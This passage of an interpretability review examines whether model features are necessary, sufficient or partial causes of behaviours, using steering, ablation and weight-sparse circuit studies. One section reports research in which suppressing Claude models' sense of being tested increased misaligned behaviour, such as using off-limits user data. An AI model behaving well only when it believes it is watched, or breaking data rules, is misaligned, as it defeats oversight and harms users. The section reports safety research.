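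At layer 24, the direction looks nearly necessary, and half the natural difference looks sufficient. But the two results are hard to reconcile, because both edits put an average activation at the midpoint, yet English prompts produced Chinese and Chinese prompts mostly produced English. The most likely explanation is that Δ and μ, which Srivastav measured on sentences from United Nations documents, don't match the model's activations when it responds to a prompt. If so, α = 0.5 may be a much larger push than it seems. Srivastav suggests that removal mostly produced English because English is the default language, but this would not explain why English prompts produced Chinese at the midpoint.

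Layer 24 is also the last layer, so a direction there may do little more than raise the scores of Chinese characters. If so, it carries out the choice of language but doesn't explain how the model made it. Srivastav reports that steering at this layer often produces repetitive text, although the result with α = 0.5 had little repetition.

Removing the direction at the last layer had a similar effect in Llama-3.2-1B, where the share of Chinese characters fell from 93 to 26 per cent. Removal worked less well for Spanish. Srivastav infers that several directions represent the choice of language and that the encoding is partly redundant. The direction is therefore probably a partial cause in most layers and may be close to a bottleneck in the last one.

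### Semantic relations measured on a probe

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* tests sets of sparse autoencoder latents for four relations between words: synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (from "dog" to "animal") and hyponymy (from "dog" to "beagle"). The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the relation and selected the latents with the largest weights in the probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used 256 of the 32,768 latents for each relation. They injected these latents into activations from pairs of unrelated words and set them to zero for pairs that had the relation.

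| Relation | Net gain in the relation's label after insertion | Pairs that lost the label after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 66% | 24% |
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% |
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% |

Randomly chosen latents had less than a tenth of the effect. The results were much weaker in Pythia-70M and GPT-2, where the gains from insertion were at most 25 and 9 per cent respectively. The results also depended on prompt wording. With an unfamiliar template, the average gain from insertion in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72 to 48 per cent, while the average loss from removal rose from 40 to 56 per cent.

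The paper concludes that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly, so it is easy to add but hard to remove, and that hyponymy depends on a more compact set of latents. The evidence for this contrast depends on the measure. Removal lowered the probe's standardised margin by 0.94 for hyponymy and only 0.18 for hypernymy, but the shares of pairs that lost the label were fairly close, at 41 per cent for hyponymy and 35 per cent for hypernymy.

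A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that all these effects are changes in the probe's output. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so changing the inputs with the largest weights will usually change the score a great deal, even if no later layer of the model uses them. Random latents have less effect partly because their weights are usually smaller. The experiment shows how the activations represent these relations, but not whether the latents are necessary or sufficient for any text the model generates.

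### Representations of being tested

AI developers have a practical reason to look for partial causes. If a chat model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, the tests are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to check for this by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested.

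Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that some of the directions were sparse autoencoder latents, while others came from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or real. Suppressing the directions made the model mention less often that it might be in a test. Transformer reports in its news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* that misaligned behaviour also increased "in some cases".

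In one scenario, the model had to train a classifier under competitive pressure, with access to user data marked as off limits. It normally refused to use the data. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "fake or suspicious content", it used the data and admitted that this broke the rules. Anthropic cautions that individual transcripts vary, but reports that suppression also made unethical behaviour more likely overall. But no form of suppression raised the rate of concerning behaviour above that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, two earlier models.

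Anthropic also examined whether these features explain the model's behaviour when nobody intervenes. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to 100 prompts that gave it a chance to misbehave. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. Natural variation of this kind gives some indication of how much a feature affects behaviour at its usual strength.

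The representation therefore appears to be a partial cause of good behaviour in these tests. Anthropic suggests that the model improved during training for several reasons, only some of which involved recognising tests. The experiment also does not show how the representation works. It might restrain the model directly, or it might lead the model to mention the test, and mentioning it then restrains the model.

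Results for later models are similar. Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's representation of being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The increases mainly concerned misuse and harmful instructions from the system prompt, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic notes that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the representation would also matter in ordinary use. According to thezvi, steering reduced what the model said about being tested more than it reduced its unspoken awareness, so the modest change in behaviour may partly reflect incomplete removal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral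 effects" so far.

Researchers outside the company have steered similar directions in open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random vectors of the same size had none of these effects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering two models towards and away from awareness of being tested. Suppressing this awareness did not increase their measured bias towards self-preservation, so the bias scores do not seem to depend on it.

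### Representations that are present without the behaviour

Some studies found that steering along a concept's direction produces a behaviour, but that a model can represent the concept without showing that behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering along a probe's direction changed how often several models said they were being tested. But a model's own representation of being tested did not reliably predict whether it would say so.

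In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, researchers rewrote test questions so that a model's accuracy at telling stages of its use apart fell below chance. A probe trained only on the original questions could still separate the stages almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. The activations still contained the information, but that was not enough for the model to answer correctly.

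Prompts can also have a stronger effect than directions. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) outputs a special marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency almost to zero, while steering vectors were less effective. The added sentence presumably changes more than the one direction that a vector represents, but the difference may also arise because researchers have to limit a vector's strength to avoid damaging the model's other abilities.

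*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) clearly shows the difference between imposed and natural strengths. It follows a preference for owls through chains of models in which later models learn from earlier ones. By the tenth generation, some models showed no preference for owls when asked without context. The researchers subtracted the original base model's activations from those of these later models and added the difference to the base model at strengths of 150 to 300. The base model then expressed the preference.

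The students already had this difference at its natural size, but it did not produce the behaviour. It may have been too small, or something else in the students may have suppressed the preference. Either way, someone who saw only the steering result would have misjudged what the direction does in a student.

### The cases compared

| Behaviour and model | Removal | Insertion | Random control | Verdict |
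|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification, Llama-3.3-70B | stopped 32 of 44 cases | 20 → 43 of 50 at the highest strength | removal only | strong partial cause |
| Giving in to pushback, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 → 13.0% | not tested | none | not necessary; sufficiency unknown |
| Giving in to pushback, Llama-3.1-8B | no clear effect | not tested | none | not necessary; sufficiency unknown |
| Writing Chinese, Qwen 3.5-2B | 89 → 18% at the last layer, no effect in early and middle layers | 0 → 95% at layer 17, 0 → 98% at the last layer | insertion only | nearly necessary at the last layer; sufficiency uncertain |
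| Semantic relations, Llama 3.1 8B | 24–62% of labels lost | net gain of 66–79% | both tests | neither shown for the model's output |
| Good behaviour when tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | some increase in misaligned behaviour | only suppression tested | some controls | probably a partial cause |

Two of the sufficiency claims rest on strengths outside the model's normal range. Jalal-Kamali's highest rate required a vector as long as the whole residual stream, and Srivastav's results at layers 17 and 18 required two or three times the natural difference between languages. The result at layer 24 is within the normal range on Srivastav's own scale, but that scale may not apply while the model is responding. The description of the semantic-latent method omits how strong the injected activations were relative to their usual values. So none of these studies clearly shows that a direction is sufficient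 for a behaviour at a strength the model itself produces.

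## Whether partial causation is the typical case

Munigety conjectured that partial causation is typical of large language models on tasks they can solve in more than one way. The more general claim is that, for most behaviours of a trained language model, most of the features that affect the behaviour are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Whether partial causation is typical depends on what counts as affecting a behaviour. Almost any edit to an activation moves the margin a little, so without a minimum effect size nearly every feature in the network qualifies, and the claim is true but not very informative. The share of features that are partial causes also doesn't measure how much those features matter. Suppose 95 features each shift a margin of +3 by 0.02, while five others are each necessary. Then 95 per cent of the features are partial causes, but an engineer who knew only about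 the other five could still switch the behaviour off.

### How many features can be decisive

Suppose that the features' contributions to a margin add up and that none of them lowers it. The margin is m when all the features are active and −b when none is, so the contributions total m + b. Removing a feature stops the answer if the feature contributes at least m, and inserting it alone produces the answer if it contributes more than b. Therefore

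number of necessary features ≤ 1 + b/m

number of sufficient features < 1 + m/b

If m and b are both 3, at most two features can be necessary or sufficient. So if a hundred features contribute, at least 98 of them are partial causes.

The result is different when the model's confidence in its answer is low. With m = 0.5 and b = 9.5, twenty features that contribute 0.5 each are all necessary. Opposing features also loosen the limits, because the supporting features then contribute more than m + b in total. The limits don't hold where features interact. For example, if a model has a hundred features, all of them are necessary in an AND model and all are sufficient in an OR model.

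Components' direct contributions add up in every transformer, although their full effects may not. Measurements in a few models suggest that this addition matters a great deal in practice. ADDER connections had the largest effect in GPT-2 small, and Llama3-8B's arithmetic relies on many weak rules. These results are evidence that partial causation is typical, though they come from a handful of tasks.

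### Superposition, training and pruning

Superposition, the slight overlap between features' directions, is another reason to expect partial causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it among the core hypotheses of the field. Suppose a later component responds to one feature's direction, and ten other features' directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with that direction. When all ten are active at strength 1, together they contribute as much along that direction as the feature itself does at strength 1. Each of the ten then has a small effect on the component, and none is likely to be necessary or sufficient for the component's behaviour.

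*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, sparse network whose computations are untangled. On this view, a feature of the larger network could be a bottleneck even if every neuron in the ordinary network is only a partial cause. Superposition therefore makes it plausible that partial causation is typical of neurons, but leaves open whether it is typical of features.

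Training rewards a larger margin even when the answer is already right, which helps explain why features are often unnecessary. It doesn't show that they are also insufficient. A feature with a perfect duplicate, for example, isn't necessary but may well be sufficient.

Pruning, or deleting parts of a trained network, often reduces its accuracy only slightly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, cite pruning studies as support for the view that only a fraction of neurons and connections is critical to a network's performance. A part that researchers can delete in this way is not necessary, but it could be a partial cause, a duplicate of a sufficient cause, or irrelevant. Successful pruning may even count against the claim that partial causation is typical. If many parts each contributed substantially to an answer, deleting most of them together should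 change it, as deleting any two features does in the two-of-three model. When the answer does not change, most of the deleted parts probably contributed very little.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, is even weaker evidence. It shows that a smaller network can produce the behaviour, but the large model may produce it differently.

### Removing thousands of latents

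Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of removals, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They studied autoencoder latents that respond to a single word and its variants, such as a plural. For each of 26,594 latents in six models, they subtracted the latent's contribution from the residual stream wherever it was active and measured the change in the word's logit. They counted removing a latent as damaging if it changed the logit by more than 0.1 on average.

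| Kind of word | Latents | Mean change in logit | Share above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

These five categories contain 69 per cent of the latents, but only about 15 per cent of those latents passed the 0.1 mark. That mark is low, because a fall of 0.1 in a word's logit reduces its odds by about 10 per cent and rarely changes which word is most likely. Removing the latents still did more damage than removing comparable random latents in 178 of the 208 layers tested, so the effects are real.

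Cho and colleagues call this result causal necessity, but it fits a partial cause better. If a feature contributes to the answer without deciding it, we would expect the logit to fall reliably but only slightly. The experiment can't settle this, because they didn't insert the latents or record whether the model's prediction changed. They also measured the score of the latent's own word as the next token, but a latent for "dog" is often active on the word "dog", where the model usually has to predict something else.

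The size of the effect depended on depth. With one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. A survey of mostly early latents would therefore find fewer features with a large effect on the output than a survey of mostly late ones. However, removals in early layers had a larger effect on the layers that followed.

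### Computations with a bottleneck

Some features do seem to decide an outcome alone. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three latents for plural nouns that made a model choose a plural verb when the researchers activated them on a singular noun, in sentences such as "The man in the park is". Two of them also did this for embedded subjects in another set of sentences. If the model itself activates these latents as strongly as the researchers did, each is sufficient on the sentences where it worked. Since several latents can do this, none of them seems to be necessary, as in the OR model.

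Stronger evidence for bottlenecks comes from Gao and colleagues, who designed transformers to have simple circuits. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

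The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two completions, for instance whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average activation over the training data. That loss corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86 per cent for the right completion. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

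The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data. They passed the isolation test, which the search had selected them to pass. They also passed a removal test, in which deleting a circuit's few nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Both neurons are necessary, so neither should be a partial cause. Only the second neuron changes between a string with double marks and one with single marks, so swapping its activation should be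 enough to switch the answer.

Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict an error in the complete model. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. A second, independent way of finding the answer would probably have prevented the error. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may rely on a similar average, although this doesn't show how many features carry it.

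The researchers also linked a sparse model to an ordinary four-layer model by training maps between their activations. They measured how one channel in the sparse model differs between strings with double marks and strings with single marks, then used the maps to make the corresponding change to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. At full strength, the edit matched the natural difference between the two kinds of string in the sparse model, so the result doesn't depend on an inflated activation. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

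These results show that a language model can have bottlenecks, but they are weaker evidence of how common bottlenecks are in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues chose simple tasks and a training method that favours small circuits. The method takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training to reach the same ability, and they have not yet scaled it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also finds a large difference between sparse and ordinary models. Many of the surviving weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but this is not true of the weights in ordinary models.

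The tests are not fully conclusive. Gao and colleagues adjusted the scale and offset of each isolated circuit's output scores, an adjustment the original model does not make. They also say that replacing the other nodes with values drawn from real inputs is a much harder test than replacing them with averages. Both tests apply to whole circuits, so they don't establish that each node is necessary.

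Even in the sparse models, components share some of the work. In the list circuit, attention layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting depth to the same channel of the residual stream, and layer 3 seems to amplify what layer 2 wrote. To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's. In the unaltered model, either contribution could be a partial cause.

### Choosing better units

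A partial cause may be a fragment of something that is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. For example, an autoencoder can split one feature across several latents. It can also miss the right features. Lamsiyah and colleagues review an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. An autoencoder that could use 20 latents per input recovered 98.4 per cent of the features, but one that could use 50 recovered 23.4 per cent. Researchers don't know how many latents per input would be right for a language model.

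The effect of removing a latent also depends on the autoencoder. In Gemma-3-1B, Cho and colleagues found a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with one family of autoencoders and in 18 of 25 layers with another. They report a larger contrast with a third family, LlamaScope, where the word's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98 per cent of latents. But the LlamaScope figures come from different models (Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1) than the figures for the other families, so the models may explain part of this contrast. A rank that barely moves also doesn't show that other latents compensated, since the removed latent may have mattered little.

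Researchers can always remove partial causes from a description by grouping features, because the set of all features that affect a behaviour will pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency almost by definition. The objection is therefore convincing only if the group is small and researchers have a reason for choosing it other than that it passes.

Even when a small group of features is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, it may not be the only such group. In the two-of-three model, A and B together are necessary and sufficient because removing both leaves a margin of −1 and inserting both gives +1. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. If a network needs any 50 of 99 equal features, every group of 50 passes both tests, and there are about 5 × 10²⁸ such groups. Finding one of them doesn't mean that its members form a natural unit.

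In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, the researchers ranked latents in Llama 3.1 8B by their weight in the probe to decide how many to edit. From a list of group sizes, they looked for the smallest with at least 90 per cent of the effect of the top 327. A group of 224 fell short, so they chose 256. The probe's score therefore depends on many small contributions, although the model's own output may not.

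The objection is strongest for sparse autoencoders, where researchers have direct evidence that the units depend on the method. It is weaker for attention heads, which are parts of the network itself. An engineer deciding whether to delete a head needs to know what that head does, regardless of any larger unit it belongs to.

### Moving the threshold

The threshold for the behaviour also affects the count. Suppose again that contributions add up, and let the threshold be any value between −b and m. A feature that contributes c is necessary if the threshold is at least m − c and sufficient if it is below −b + c. Between these values it is a partial cause, so

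share of thresholds at which the feature is a partial cause = 1 − 2c/(m + b)

as long as c is at most half the total. For feature A of the two-of-three model this is 1 − 4/6, or one third. For a feature that supplies a tenth of the total, it is 80 per cent. The choice of threshold therefore matters a lot for features with large effects and much less for those with small ones. If most features that affect a behaviour make small contributions, moving the threshold won't change the status of many of them.

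For the choice of a next token, zero is a natural threshold because the model's most likely answer changes there. Behaviours such as politeness or caution have no natural threshold, so researchers who study them could report how the count changes over a range of thresholds.

The minimum effect a feature must have to be counted is harder to justify. Lowering it adds features with small effects, most of which will be partial causes, while raising it leaves only the large contributors, which are more likely to pass one of the tests. A reported share of partial causes therefore means little without the minimum used to calculate it.

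### Several explanations of one network

All these objections assume that a network has one correct description, which researchers might miss. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to try every circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

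The researchers ran each possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test input. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations in each circuit and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

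The number 85 overstates how many separate mechanisms the network contains, because a circuit and a slightly larger circuit that includes it count as two. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network in the study had exactly one interpretation.

Two results from Méloux and colleagues suggest opposite conclusions about language models. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so language models might also have fewer because they learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations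 to disappear at scale has to show why.

Both algorithms output 1 when exactly one of A and B is true, but their intermediate results are different kinds of partial cause. The first algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both" and requires both results to be true, so each is necessary but not sufficient. The second computes "A and not B" and "B and not A", and either result is sufficient without being necessary. Two of the four possible inputs produce a 1, so a removal test can use those two and an insertion test can use the other two.

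| Variable | Removal stops the 1 | Insertion produces a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "A or B" | on both inputs | on one of two |
| "A and not B" | on one of two | on both inputs |

A researcher who finds the first algorithm will report a feature that is necessary but not sufficient, while one who finds the second will report one that is sufficient but not necessary. Both can be right, because they are reporting on different variables and the network responds to interventions on either. But neither can say whether the network's features in general are necessary, sufficient or partial without choosing a description of the network.

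If a researcher sets a given activation to a given value, the margin changes by the same amount however the activation is interpreted. Researchers can therefore safely call a particular activation a partial cause if they state the baseline, but it is riskier to say the same of the concept they believe the activation represents.

When a network has several working circuits, a neuron that belongs to all of them is necessary, because the network without it is a circuit that does not work. A neuron that belongs to only some of them may also be necessary in the full network, where other components may oppose the answer. Counting the minimal working circuits that contain a neuron would measure its importance much as the NESS test does, but only in networks small enough to search completely.

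### The missing base rate

The claim is about most features and most behaviours, so testing it requires knowing what share of features in a representative sample fail both tests. No such figure seems to have been published, although one could have gone unnoticed in such a large literature. The closest studies don't provide one. Cho and colleagues tested thousands of latents, but only by removal. The study of semantic relations used both tests, but it tested groups of latents and measured a probe's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both tests on every attention head in GPT-2 small, but only for a few selected tasks, and they compared effects on the margin instead of counting changed answers.

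A study of how common partial causation is would start with a random sample of next-token predictions from ordinary text, because researchers tend to choose tasks that they expect to have a simple circuit. For each prediction, the margin would be the highest logit minus the second highest. The insertion test would also require a matching text on which the second token has a higher logit than the first. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods for locating circuits and causal variables, could provide better understood tasks for comparison.

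To estimate how common partial causes are, researchers would draw features at random from those whose effect exceeds a minimum fixed in advance. They would choose the features on one set of texts and measure their effects on another, to avoid favouring features whose effect was large by chance on the first set. The sample should include attention heads, neurons and latents from several autoencoders, since a share of partial causes that held for only one kind of unit would reflect that kind of unit more than the model.

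Each feature would then be tested both by removal, using at least two baselines, and by insertion, using only strengths that occur naturally. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how often an arbitrary change passes each test. Repeating some removals with later components frozen would separate features that contribute little from those whose removal later components compensate for.

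With 1,000 predictions and 100 features for each, the main tests would take 300,000 runs, because each feature needs two baseline runs and one insertion run. That is about twice as many runs as it takes to estimate the Shapley values of GPT-2 small's heads from a thousand random orders. There may be no way to do it with less compute. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports finding no computational or analytic shortcut for establishing what individual latents mean and how they relate to each other. Features tested on the same prediction are likely to give similar results, so the precision of the estimated share would depend mainly on the number of predictions. With 1,000 predictions, its standard error would be at most about 1.6 percentage points.

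The results would show what share of features are necessary only, sufficient only, both or neither, at several thresholds and several minimum effects. The claim that partial causation is typical would be strongly supported if most features were neither, for every kind of unit and any reasonable minimum effect. It would be false if most features were necessary, sufficient or both. If the share that were neither changed greatly from one autoencoder to the next, there would be no general answer.
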